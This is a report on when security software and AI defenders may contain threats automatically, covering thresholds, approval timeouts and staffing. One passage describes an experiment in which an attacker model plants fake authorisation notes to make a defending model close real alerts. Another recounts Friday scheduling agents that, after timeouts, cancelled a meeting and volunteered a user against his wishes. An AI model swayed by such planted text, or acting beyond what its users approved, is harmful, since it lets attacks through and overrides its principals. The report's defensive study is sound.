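The threshold works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts it rates at 90% turn out to be real. The confidence number that a language model writes next to its verdict may not be calibrated. Canale's trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.91 would have meant accepting none of the verdicts instead of all of them.

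A confidence figure may or may not already account for how rare attacks are. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which one event in 100 is an incident, a false alert loses one minute, and a missed intrusion loses ten. Its formula includes the base rate and produces a threshold of 91%, whereas C/(C + L) gives 9%. The higher threshold would suit a detector that scores events as if attacks and harmless activity were equally common. But the method applies it to the probability of an incident given the evidence, which should already reflect the base rate. An alert with a 50% chance of being real would then go unanswered, even though ignoring it loses five minutes on average and responding loses half a minute. Before setting a threshold, a SOC should ask the vendor whether the product's confidence figure already includes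 the base rate.

Calibration also degrades over time. Canale tested a malware detector with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In two of the following eleven months, the detector flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of harmless files, although it still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. A similar sixfold rise in false positives would cut the 9% in the earlier example to under 2%.

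One precaution is to have the software record what it would have done before allowing it to act. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends 30 days of this for Defender's blocking rules. A month is usually long enough to count the harmless programs or computers that a rule would have blocked, but it is too short to measure how many attacks the rule would catch, because most organisations won't have enough attacks in that time.

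For some detectors, no threshold automates enough alerts. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) considers software that estimates which kind of attack an alert represents and acts only if exactly one kind passes the threshold. Suppose the two likeliest kinds score 45% and 40% for one alert, and 30% and 25% for another. The first alert needs a threshold between 40% and 45% and the second needs one between 25% and 30%, so no single threshold lets the software act on both. A SOC doesn't need to know which alerts were real to calculate the largest share that any one threshold could automate, because the calculation uses only the software's scores. If that share is too small, calibrating the threshold further won't help.

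### Attackers who exploit the rule

An attacker who knows what triggers a containment action can trigger it on purpose. Repeatedly typing wrong passwords may lock an employee's account, and forged traffic that seems to come from a supplier may get the supplier blocked. Past alerts are then a poor guide to p, because the attacker controls how often these alerts occur. Fixed limits protect better than a more precise threshold. The SOC can cap the number of isolations per hour, or forbid the software to block certain addresses. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* recommends the second kind of rule. The list of protected addresses has to be short, because an attacker who takes over one of them can't be blocked automatically.

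Attackers can also make a real attack look harmless. Canale had a language model play an attacker who planted cover stories in the data the defending model read, such as a note that the operations team had authorised an urgent repair. The attacker saw only the defending model's verdict and could try again. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, closed 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have flagged at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against the stronger Gemini 4, the cover stories succeeded 17% of the time at the first attempt, and the rate was no higher within four attempts. Canale then added a fixed policy that let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. This cut the attacker's success rate to 30% against the small model and 8% against Gemini 4.

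### Planning several moves ahead

The cost threshold treats each alert as a single decision, but the attacker responds to what the defender does. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020), from the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, describes a planner that looks further ahead. The planner treats defence as a partially observable Markov decision problem, in which it must choose a series of actions without being sure what state the network is in. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates the probabilities after every sensor reading and simulates what might follow from each action.

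The smallest example has two valuable machines, each behind an intermediate one. The defender gains 10 points for every turn in which both valuable machines are safe, and loses 800 if the attacker reaches one. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting an intermediate machine and 50 for resetting everything. If the attacker is usually idle, the defender has time to wait for more sensor readings before resetting anything. Even so, the best plan has to cover many contingencies, such as a run of false alarms that hides a real compromise. Some plans for this network had more than 100,000 decision points.

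The value of an action depends on the alternatives. Suppose an attacker steals a password and uses it to reach a server. Restoring the server removes the attacker, but they can log straight back in with the stolen password. Disabling the account ends the attack, so the planner chooses that unless disabling accounts is too disruptive. Similarly, once the attacker has used the employee's password to open a file server, isolating the laptop in the accounts department prevents much less damage than it would have a few minutes earlier, so a fixed L in a playbook is out of date.

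Booker and Musman chose the point values "somewhat arbitrarily" and tested the planner only in simulation. They argue persuasively for automating the calculation, but a SOC manager cannot read and approve a plan with 100,000 decision points.

### Tiers by action and environment

Two designs from 2026 use simple tiers instead. SENTINEL-RL separates containment actions that can be reversed, such as ending a login session, from those that can't, such as wiping data. It also puts disconnecting a computer in the highest tier, which needs an analyst's approval, although an analyst can usually reconnect the machine. Requiring approval for this makes more sense for a payment server than for an ordinary laptop.

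The design is also inconsistent about its middle tier, which is meant to run automatically even though another part of the description requires a person's approval for any change to the infrastructure. The design's more useful idea is to try each action on a simulated copy of the network first. This could show that an action would isolate the only server that translates names into network addresses, without which most other systems would stop working.

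In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes permission tiers for AI agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many computers. Permission depends on both the action and the environment in which the agent takes it. Programmers write software in the development environment, test it in staging and serve customers from production.

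| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Change a running system | Automatic | Notifies people | Needs approval |
| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

The environment is a rough but convenient guide to C, because a mistake interrupts a few programmers in development but customers in production. The scheme checks the details of a request as well as its type. For example, an agent may change how many copies of an application are running, but it may not set the number to zero, which would shut the application down. Each approval covers one exact request and then expires, so the agent can't use it for something else. Kubernetes itself enforces some of the limits, and these hold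 even if an attacker takes control of the agent. If the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, it must stop and hand the problem to a person.

The table doesn't include L or p, so an agent that is almost certain of an attack on a production system needs the same approval as one with a vague suspicion. A SOC could fix this by adding an exception for urgent, reversible containment. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the scheme works, and acknowledges that such a policy can forbid actions known to be harmful but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

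### What practitioners weigh

For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024, asking how much autonomy they would give AI for each of their own tasks. Most of the experts were senior managers, and the group averaged 15 years of experience.

Many of the experts' considerations fit the cost threshold. They asked how error-prone the AI was, how far the consequences of a mistake would spread and whether someone could reverse them. If an attack would be very damaging and the response was reversible, they preferred the AI to act quickly, even if someone had to undo the action later. They were more cautious about medical systems and critical infrastructure. They also considered urgency. One expert pointed out that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection.

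Trust also mattered to the experts, though it isn't in the formula. They wanted to understand why an AI had reached a conclusion, and expected to start it on minor tasks and give it more freedom as they gained experience with it. Seven said they did not trust AI at all. Some of this caution is reasonable, because a manager who has never seen a system's error rate doesn't know p and has good reason to begin with harmless tasks. But experience with routine alerts is weak evidence of how the system will handle a rare, unfamiliar attack.

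The experts generally wanted to approve isolating computers during major incidents, but would let AI configure firewalls and inform them afterwards. They were willing to fully automate continuous monitoring and assigning user privileges. The latter is more surprising, because granting the wrong person administrator rights could do far more damage than isolating a laptop. The experts had trouble finding uses for a level at which the AI acts unless a person vetoes it, although many wanted a veto over actions with serious consequences.

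Roch and colleagues recorded experts' opinions rather than their decisions, and most of the experts regarded AI as hypothetical for most of their daily tasks. Analysts who work night shifts might answer differently from the managers who write the policies. The interviews took place almost three years ago, before AI agents became much more capable.

### How reliable AI defenders are

In more recent tests, AI systems could change a test network during a simulated attack. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. Language models examined the network's records and could block a connection by submitting a report in a fixed format. The models contained the attack in 13 trials, between 26 and 76 seconds after the first request to the model. In the other five, the attacker infected seven computers and stole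 four files.

GPT-5.2 contained all six attacks it faced, Claude 3.5 Haiku five of six and GPT-4o mini two of six. In four of the five failures, the model did not submit a valid final report, so the software did nothing. In the fifth, the model classified the attack as unconfirmed. An approval gate would not have helped in any of these cases, because there was no proposed action for a person to approve.

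Every block hit the attacker's connection, but every trial included an attack. Barbieri and colleagues did not test the models on a network with only harmless activity, so they can't say how often the models would block something innocent. Without that figure, a SOC can't calculate p for its own network. The trials also repeated one attack scenario, so GPT-5.2's perfect score may not carry over to other attacks.

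SENTINEL-RL provides some evidence about false positives. On eight days of real login records containing a planned attack, 91% of the events it flagged belonged to the attack, and it found 87% of the attack's events. Both figures are good, and 91% is well above the 17% threshold for the payment server. But they measure how accurately the system classified old records, not the effects of containment, and the 91% would fall on a network where attacks are rarer.

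Prinos and Brush tested a commercial product, Microsoft Defender, in an eight-computer laboratory. Two AI agents chose which of Defender's blocking rules to turn on, and an automated attacker then tried to break in. One rule, meant to stop password theft by tools such as Mimikatz, fired 55 times during the attacker's 370 attempts, mostly on harmless Windows activity. Defender's records leave out some repeated events, so the rule may have stopped more attempts than they show. Even so, an agent that counted each block as a success would have badly overestimated how well the rule worked.

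Defender's own automation also changed during the experiment. It blocked a user's activity 111 times in one test attack and 991 times in another two days later, with the same settings. Alerts left over from earlier tests may have contributed, since Prinos and Brush found that these made Defender more aggressive. If a SOC had measured the product's error rate in the first test, that figure would have been wrong by the second.

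The most encouraging results come from limiting in advance what the model may decide. In Canale's best design, simpler software first detected 127 of 209 simulated attacks and sent the 102 clearest or riskiest straight to analysts. Gemini 4 could influence only the remaining 25, and all of them stayed in the analysts' queue. Gemini 4 also cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulated networks, however, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of the kinds that Canale had kept out of the design process, so most of those attacks would never have reached a containment decision.

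## Asking a person, waiting, and acting if no answer comes

Designers of software that asks an analyst to approve an action must decide beforehand how long it will wait and what it will do if no answer comes. The most detailed theory of these choices comes from office software rather than security. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* after their scheduling assistants cancelled meetings that should have gone ahead.

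### Strategies for handing over a decision

Most earlier researchers had the software choose once, either deciding by itself or handing the decision to a person and waiting. LookOut, a calendar assistant from the late 1990s, compared the value of acting, doing nothing and asking, but it assumed that the user would answer promptly. Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the software works through until somebody makes the decision.

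A strategy can be written as a string of letters. H gives the decision to a human, A gives it to the agent (the software), and a number in brackets is the longest wait in minutes. H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, then letting the software decide. A by itself is full automation, and H by itself is an approval gate with no timeout. Another letter, D, is a step that allows more time for the decision. In the scheduling software, D postponed the meeting. In a SOC, it could temporarily block a laptop's outgoing connections.

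The model needs four inputs to compare strategies:

- the quality of each party's decisions (Q), which reflects both how often they are wrong and how much their mistakes cost
- the probability that the person answers at each moment, P(t)
- the total cost of leaving the decision unmade until time t, W(t)
- the cost of a D step, and how far it pushes back the cost of delay.

The expected utility of a strategy is the quality of the decision minus the cost of waiting for it, averaged over all the times at which an answer might arrive. For a strategy that asks a person, waits until time T and then acts, it is

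EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Qₕ − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Qₐ − W(T)]

The first part covers the cases where the person answers in time. S(T) is the probability that the person has not answered by T. In that case, the software decides after all the losses from the delay have occurred.

Suppose a person's decision is worth 100 points and the software's is worth 0, and each minute of delay subtracts 2 points. The person takes five minutes to answer on average, with the same chance of answering in every minute. Under H(5)A, the person answers in time 63% of the time and the average wait is about three minutes, so it is worth 63 − 6 = 57 points. Acting at once is worth 0. Waiting indefinitely is worth 90, since the average wait of five minutes loses only 10 points. With these numbers, any timeout is worse than waiting for the answer.

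The best strategy depends on these numbers. Scerri and colleagues proved that no strategy is best in every situation, and that for any number of D steps, there is some situation in which exactly that number is best.

### The Electric Elves

Ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used scheduling software called Electric Elves from June to December 2000. Each had a software agent named Friday, which tracked its user's location, rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give presentations and ordered lunch. Its hardest task was deciding whether a user would reach a meeting on time. Without asking the user, who generally knew the answer, Friday could only estimate it from the user's location. But asking took time, and colleagues might already be waiting in the meeting room.

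The first version of Friday learned from users' past answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues turned up for meetings and waited for news that never came. The researchers then added a five-minute timeout, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered within five minutes. Another, after a similar timeout, volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe was unwilling to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because its rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

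Five minutes was a poor timeout for Friday because response times varied so much. Users took about five minutes to answer a message on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld device and two days to decide about giving a presentation. If the chance of an answer is the same in every minute, 63% of answers at the office computer arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% on the handheld device and 0.2% of decisions about presentations. Friday would therefore almost always act on presentations without the user's answer.

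The researchers replaced the learned rules with a planner that chose the best next step for each of about 2,800 situations, which differed in such things as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and the number of earlier postponements. They also estimated the value of some simple strategies:

| Situation | Act at once | Wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
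|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −200,000 trillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from delay grows exponentially, and no late meeting does that much harm. How the strategies rank is more informative. Asking and then acting was worth roughly two or three times as much as acting at once when the user was in the office, but it added nothing when the user was away from a large meeting.

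Over seven months the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those changes on their own. None of the earlier disasters happened again. This before-and-after account comes from the system's inventors, who were also among its users, and it doesn't count smaller mistakes. It is good evidence that the two earlier designs were bad, but weaker evidence that the planner's choices were close to the best possible.

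The researchers also tested the model on randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When delay did little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and wait. When delay did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that person a brief chance to answer and then act. Strategies with more transfers were mostly useful when the harm from delay was moderate.

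In a separate experiment, the planner asked users most often when keeping colleagues waiting would do moderate harm. Friday could safely decide alone when a delay would do little harm, because a mistake would do little harm too, and it couldn't wait for an answer when a delay would do a lot. If the same holds in a SOC, approval gates are most useful for moderately urgent alerts, and more urgent alerts may be bad ones to ask about even though those decisions matter more.

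Choosing a presenter didn't need a planner, because the conditions hardly changed from week to week. Three lines of code that asked, waited and then acted could replace it, and they closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the planner did. Users could also set fixed rules, such as forbidding Friday to act alone when they were in their office at the time of a meeting. A SOC could forbid software to isolate the payroll server without approval on the night before payday, whatever the calculation recommends.

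In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose using transfer-of-control strategies to govern when today's AI agents act, ask for authorisation or return control. They say the models would have to account for the uncertain effects of an agent's tools, whether its actions are reversible, its permissions and whether a person is available. The original transfer-of-control model also considers only one decision at a time, but a person who receives many requests at once will answer each more slowly.

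### When to stop waiting

The best timeout is the T that maximises the expected utility, which calculus can find. The result is easier to understand by considering one more minute of waiting. Suppose nobody has answered yet. Let h be the chance that an answer arrives in the next minute, B the advantage of the person's decision over the software's (Qₕ − Qₐ), and w the cost of another minute's delay. The extra minute gains hB on average and costs w, so the software should keep waiting while

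hB > w

and should act when hB falls to w. The minutes it has already waited don't appear in the rule, except through what they reveal about h. An equation of the same form appears in *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue* (2017), about when a customer should give up on a queue.

If h and w are constant, the comparison has the same result every minute, so the software should either wait indefinitely or act at once, and a ten-minute timeout is never the best choice. In the earlier example, h is 0.2, so another minute of waiting gains 20 points and loses 2. This is still true after an hour of silence, so the software should keep waiting. If the person took an hour to answer on average, another minute would gain only 1.7 points, less than the 2 it loses, and the software should act at once.

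Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments*, proved a similar result for call centres. If every minute of waiting is equally bad for the caller, a rational caller either hangs up immediately or stays until someone answers. Real callers often give up partway. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* describes two changes to the theory that allow for this: each minute of waiting can be worse than the last, or there can be some chance that nobody will ever answer. Both conditions are realistic in a SOC.

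Each minute of delay does more harm than the last if an intruder spends the first few minutes looking around a laptop and the next few opening file servers. Suppose a minute's delay does 2 points of harm at first, and this rate doubles every five minutes. It reaches 20 points per minute after about 17 minutes, and the software should then stop waiting, even if an analyst is definitely on duty.

When the software has no confirmation that anyone is there, ten minutes without an answer suggests that the office is empty, because an analyst on duty would probably have answered by then. As the wait continues, the estimated chance of an answer in the next minute falls, and eventually it is too low to justify more delay.

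The rule accounts only for the next minute, so it can fail when h is about to rise. For example, at 06:50 the chance of an answer in the next minute may be zero, but waiting may still be worthwhile if an analyst's shift starts at 07:00.

### A timeout for a person who may not be there

Suppose again that the person's advantage is 100 points, delay costs 2 points a minute, and an analyst who is on duty takes five minutes to answer on average. This time there is only a probability a that anyone is on duty. After t minutes of silence, that probability has fallen to

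a e^(−t/5) / (a e^(−t/5) + 1 − a)

An answer in the next minute has a 20% chance if someone is on duty and none otherwise. Another minute's wait therefore gains 20 points times the current probability that someone is there. This equals the 2-point cost when the probability is 10%, so the software should act once silence has reduced it to that level. Solving for the time gives

T = 5 ln[9a / (1 − a)]

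The best timeout is about 22 minutes if a is 90% and about four minutes if a is 20%. If a is 10% or less, the software should act at once. The table shows the average gain over acting at once, in points, for the best timeout and for two fixed timeouts.

| Chance that someone is on duty | Best timeout | Gain with best timeout | Gain with 5 minutes | Gain with 22 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 minutes | 76 | 50 | 76 |
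| 50% | 11 minutes | 29 | 23 | 22 |
| 20% | 4 minutes | 4 | 3 | −17 |
| 5% | Act at once | 0 | −7 | −37 |

With a 22-minute timeout, the average wait is under seven minutes, because an analyst who is on duty usually answers much sooner. At night, when there is a 20% chance that someone is on duty, the same timeout is 17 points worse than not asking. The fixed five-minute timeout is never disastrous in this example, but it loses a third of the benefit when the SOC is well staffed.

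When someone is probably there, the best timeout depends little on the estimate of B. Doubling the person's advantage to 200 points raises the timeout only from 22 minutes to 26. If the chance that someone is there is 20%, the same change raises it from four minutes to eight, but asking is worth little in that case. A designer will usually gain more by finding out whether someone is on duty than by refining the other numbers. If the staff rota reliably shows that nobody is there, the software has no reason to wait for an answer.

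### Pauses and timeouts in current tools

*Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial from the security-tool vendor LimaCharlie, implements almost exactly the case of the accounts department's laptop. A rule detects Mimikatz or a similar password-stealing program and sends a message to the SOC's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The message names the computer and the program, and has "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. If an analyst approves, a playbook isolates the computer. If the analyst refuses, the playbook marks it for closer monitoring for 24 hours.

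The playbook waits 600 seconds for an answer and, if none comes, treats the request as "denied". If the alert arrives at 23:00 on Saturday and nobody is watching Slack, then at 23:10 the playbook marks the laptop for monitoring and leaves it connected. In Scerri and colleagues' notation this is H(10)A, with the software's decision fixed in advance as a refusal. Changing one word in the configuration would make the playbook isolate the laptop when nobody answers.

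The rule sends at most one request per computer per hour to keep a noisy program from flooding the channel. So if the attacker runs Mimikatz again at 23:15, the SOC gets another alert but no new approval request until midnight. The sample playbook also gives "denied" as the reason whether an analyst refused or nobody answered. The two cases differ only in the responder's name, which is "timeout" when nobody answered.

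Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring computer records, uses much longer waits. According to its *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, an approval step in its current software waits 24 hours by default and a step with a form waits 72 hours. If nobody responds, the step fails. In another version, the form step waits indefinitely unless the administrator sets a time limit for the whole workflow. Elastic's sample workflow for isolating a possibly compromised computer allows 72 hours for an answer. A wait that long could suit a request to delete old accounts, but an attacker would probably finish long before it ended.

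Elastic can also send Slack links that let people approve a request without signing in to Elastic. These links probably get quicker answers, but Elastic warns against using them for destructive actions or ones that affect live systems, because anyone with the link can use it. So for the actions that most need a quick decision, an analyst may have to find a computer and sign in first, which lowers h.

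### Refusing, proceeding or asking someone else

LimaCharlie's example and Elastic's workflows treat no answer as a refusal, as Microsoft Defender's approval queue did. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* argues for this default. It says an approval should rest on current evidence, so an old request should expire rather than run later. It advises "don't convert silence into approval" and says the record of every action should name the person who approved it.

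In one example, a server is using out-of-date prices, and the software waits up to 30 minutes for permission to clear them. Nobody is trying to make that fault worse, but an intruder benefits from every refusal and can choose to attack when refusals are most likely. An intruder with administrator rights might also lock the analysts' accounts so that they can't answer. Refusing by default is therefore safer for routine maintenance than for containment.

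A timeout that ends in refusal only prevents someone from approving the action on old evidence. It doesn't protect the laptop, which stays connected during the wait and afterwards. As long as the evidence is still good, there is little reason to keep the timeout short, and it makes sense to leave the request open while the software tries to reach somebody else.

Proceeding by default does limit how long an attacker has. It suits actions that the software would have taken if it couldn't ask anyone, which depends on how much harm a wrong action would do and how likely the attack is to be real. A timeout alone gives the software no new information. Friday had no more information about the weekly research meeting after five minutes of silence, so the timeout only postponed a bad decision. A SOC's software can use the wait to check whether the stolen password has appeared elsewhere or whether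 the company has hired testers that week. Stronger evidence of an attack makes proceeding easier to justify, and the software can drop the request if the evidence weakens.

Escalation gives the decision to another person. LimaCharlie suggests that when the first request times out, the playbook could ask managers in a second channel, with a shorter timeout, and isolate the computer if they don't answer either. If the first timeout is ten minutes, the second is five, and nobody answers, the attacker has 15 minutes before the computer is isolated. The second request is worthwhile only if the managers are likely enough to answer and can judge the evidence. Mirsky and colleagues point out that escalation is ineffective when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

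Asking two people at once is faster than asking them in turn. If two analysts on duty each take five minutes on average and answer independently, the first answer arrives after two and a half minutes on average. But this interrupts an extra person, and each may assume that the other will deal with the request. Scerri and colleagues left simultaneous requests out of their model, but Elastic's software supports them by accepting the first response and rejecting later ones.

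### Containment that buys time

The software can also take a mild action while it waits, which is the D step in the model. On Saturday night, it could block the laptop's connections to the file servers for half an hour and phone an analyst. If the analyst decides the alert is a false positive, the software lifts the block. If nobody answers, it can still isolate the laptop.

Suppose that such a block reduces the cost of delay in the earlier example from 2 points a minute to 0.5.

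| Chance that someone is on duty | Best timeout without the block | Best timeout with the block | Value of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 minutes | 29 minutes | 10 |
| 50% | 11 minutes | 18 minutes | 14 |
| 20% | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 9 |
| 5% | Act at once | 4 minutes | 1 |

The block is worth using if the disruption it causes is less than the value in the last column. That value is highest when it is most uncertain whether an analyst is on duty. The wait is usually short anyway if an analyst is almost certainly there. If there is almost no chance of one, the software will end up deciding itself, so the block mostly adds disruption. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how quickly people answer.

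Their results also suggest using one long block instead of several short ones. The Friday agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times would have annoyed people less by postponing it once for an hour. The later planner gave each further postponement a larger penalty and ruled out a fourth. A temporary block that keeps renewing itself has the same problem, because an employee who has lost access to the file servers six times for five minutes can't plan around it.

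Attackers look for a way around a delay, unlike people waiting for a meeting. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation that the security company CrowdStrike traced. An AI agent was blocked on its first route to the organisation's main login server and tried a second route 29 seconds later. Seventeen minutes after that, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server. Blocking one route delayed the attack by about half a minute. Cutting the laptop off from everything except the SOC's own tools should delay an attacker for longer, but it also disrupts the employee more and doesn't stop an attacker who is already using a password from another machine.

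### How fast attackers move

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the time from gaining control of one computer to reaching another on the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), which introduced the measure, reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Average breakout time was 1 hour and 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report, covering 2024.

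Breakout time starts when the attacker gets in, but the timeout starts only when the software sends its request. If detection takes ten minutes, a 22-minute timeout ends 32 minutes after the attacker gets in, three minutes later than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. Some attackers are also faster than average. If breakout times followed the same kind of distribution as the analysts' response times in the example, 29% of attackers would have moved on within ten minutes and 53% within 22. This distribution is an assumption, since CrowdStrike gives only the average and the extreme.

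Attackers who break into a network often hand their access to another group, which may launch ransomware, and this handover has become faster. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time before it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. After a minor-looking alert about the first break-in, a SOC used to have most of a working day before the more dangerous group arrived, but that group may now be there before an analyst has read the alert.

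The 2025 figures probably understate the speed of current attacks. Microsoft found that attackers using AI now take minutes rather than days to steal passwords and data and spread between computers (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). CrowdStrike recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, according to Columbus, and one of its executives estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. The company is now moving away from breakout time, but its executives haven't agreed on a replacement. Security companies sell automation, so they have a commercial interest in describing attacks as too fast for people. Still, the figures from CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft all indicate that attacks are getting faster.

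Defenders can be far slower than any sensible timeout. In September 2026, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. By its own account, the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to make a first response and another nine hours to contain it. A company with a staffed SOC should respond faster, but any organisation whose experts must travel in from home could face similar delays.

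When an attack moves quickly, it may be better for the software to act before asking, even if an analyst is at the next desk. In the earlier cost example, isolating the laptop had a 9% chance of preventing a $20,000 loss, and an analyst's answer was worth at most $180. If the chance to prevent that loss disappears evenly over 29 minutes, each minute of waiting costs about $62 (9% of $20,000, divided by 29). Waiting for an analyst who takes five minutes on average would therefore cost about $310, which is more than the answer is worth. The software should isolate the laptop at once and let the analyst reconnect it if the alert was false. Asking first would be worthwhile only if the analyst answered in less than about three minutes on average.

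An approval gate can't stop a 27-second breakout unless the software contains the computer while it waits for an answer. Many intrusions are much slower. The attackers who hit Ireland's health service were in its network for weeks before they launched their ransomware, so an alert that waited until Monday morning for an answer could still have helped. The first alert seldom shows whether an intrusion is fast or slow, so a SOC that sets its timeouts for slow intrusions risks responding too late to a fast one.

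## Changing the level of autonomy with who is on duty

The best timeout for an approval request depends mostly on whether anyone is there to answer, so the software needs a way to find out. It can check the duty rota, page whoever is on call, look for an acknowledgement or see whether an analyst has been active recently, but any of these methods can give the wrong answer.

### How software can tell whether anyone is there

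A rota shows who is supposed to be working, so it is wrong whenever somebody is ill or swaps shifts without updating it. It also has to record what each person is authorised to approve. Under Triage Warden's *Approval Levels*, part of the manual for an AI incident-response tool, isolating a computer needs a senior analyst's approval. Senior analysts can pass their approval rights to a deputy before they go away, but they have to remember to do it.

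Paging software uses the rota to contact people. According to *Incidents*, part of the manual for the paging service PagerDuty, the service contacts the person on call by app, phone, text or email, and tries the next person on the list if nobody acknowledges the message in time. If the rota has a gap and nobody is on call, PagerDuty doesn't create an incident, so a playbook could wait ten minutes for an answer to a message that no one received.

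Paging services also fail. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) describes an outage that began just before midnight in New York and affected some of the company's US customers. At its worst, the service rejected about 95% of the events from customers' systems. Over three and a half hours, about 23% of notifications arrived at least five minutes late, which would use up half of a ten-minute timeout. During such an outage, a security system could wrongly conclude that no one is on duty when the office is fully staffed.

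An acknowledgement is better evidence, since it usually means that somebody has picked up a phone. But it stops PagerDuty from trying anyone else until another timeout ends, so if an analyst acknowledges an incident and falls back asleep, the SOC can be worse off than if the analyst had never woken. Splunk's *Auto-resolve and pop-out-of-ack* warns that people may forget or ignore incidents they acknowledged at night, and Splunk offers a setting that restarts paging if nobody resolves the incident within a chosen time. Sometimes an acknowledgement doesn't involve a person. Check Point's *Acknowledge Alert* describes a playbook step that acknowledges a PagerDuty incident automatically. It is safer for the software to count only a reply to its own question as evidence that someone is there.

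Recent activity can show whether an analyst is around before the software asks them a question. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a system that forecast when office workers would return to their computers, based on the time of day and how long they had been away. It could report the time by which a user was 90% likely to be back, or tell the sender of an urgent email that the recipient would probably return within 90 minutes. A SOC could use such a forecast to decide whether to wait for an analyst's answer. But activity is easy to misread. An analyst who is on the phone about another incident types nothing, and an attacker using an analyst's stolen password can be mistaken for that analyst.

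When the signals conflict, it is usually safer for the software to act as if no analyst is there, while still sending the request. If an analyst is there after all, the software may isolate a computer without asking, but the analyst can reconnect it within minutes. Waiting for an absent analyst would leave the attacker free to act until the request times out.

### When attackers strike

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware and carried out 79% of the data thefts outside the victim's local business hours.

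Those percentages are high partly because most of the week is outside business hours. Sophos defines normal working hours as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, which is 50 of the week's 168 hours, so attacks launched at random times would fall outside them 70% of the time. Hour for hour, ransomware was still about three times as likely outside business hours as within them, and data theft about 1.6 times as likely. Sophos also found that, of 321 attacks since 2023 whose starting time it could establish, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., a sixth of the day.

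Attackers may deliberately launch ransomware at night. Analysts may also stop more of the daytime attacks before the ransomware starts, which would leave a cluster of launches at night even if attackers ignored the time of day. Most of the victims were small (84% had fewer than 1,000 employees) and may have had nobody on duty at night. Either explanation is a reason to worry about unstaffed nights.

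It is less clear that weekends are especially dangerous. The *2025 Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), a survey by the security company Semperis, found that 52% of ransomware attacks fell on a weekend or holiday, although weekends are only 29% of days. But Sophos found that ransomware launches were spread almost evenly across the week. Sophos is probably the better guide because it used investigators' timelines, while Semperis relied on what respondents reported. If Sophos is right, about 60% of launches came on weekday nights, and a rule that relaxed approval only at weekends would miss most launches.

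The launch is usually one of the last steps in an attack. In Sophos's cases, the median time from the start of an attack to its detection was three days. Analysts who resolve the day's suspicious alerts before going home can therefore prevent some of the hard decisions at night, but not all, because attackers took a median of only 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that manages a company's logins. At that pace, an attacker who broke in at 11 p.m. would get that far by about 2:30 a.m.

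### A block that nobody approved

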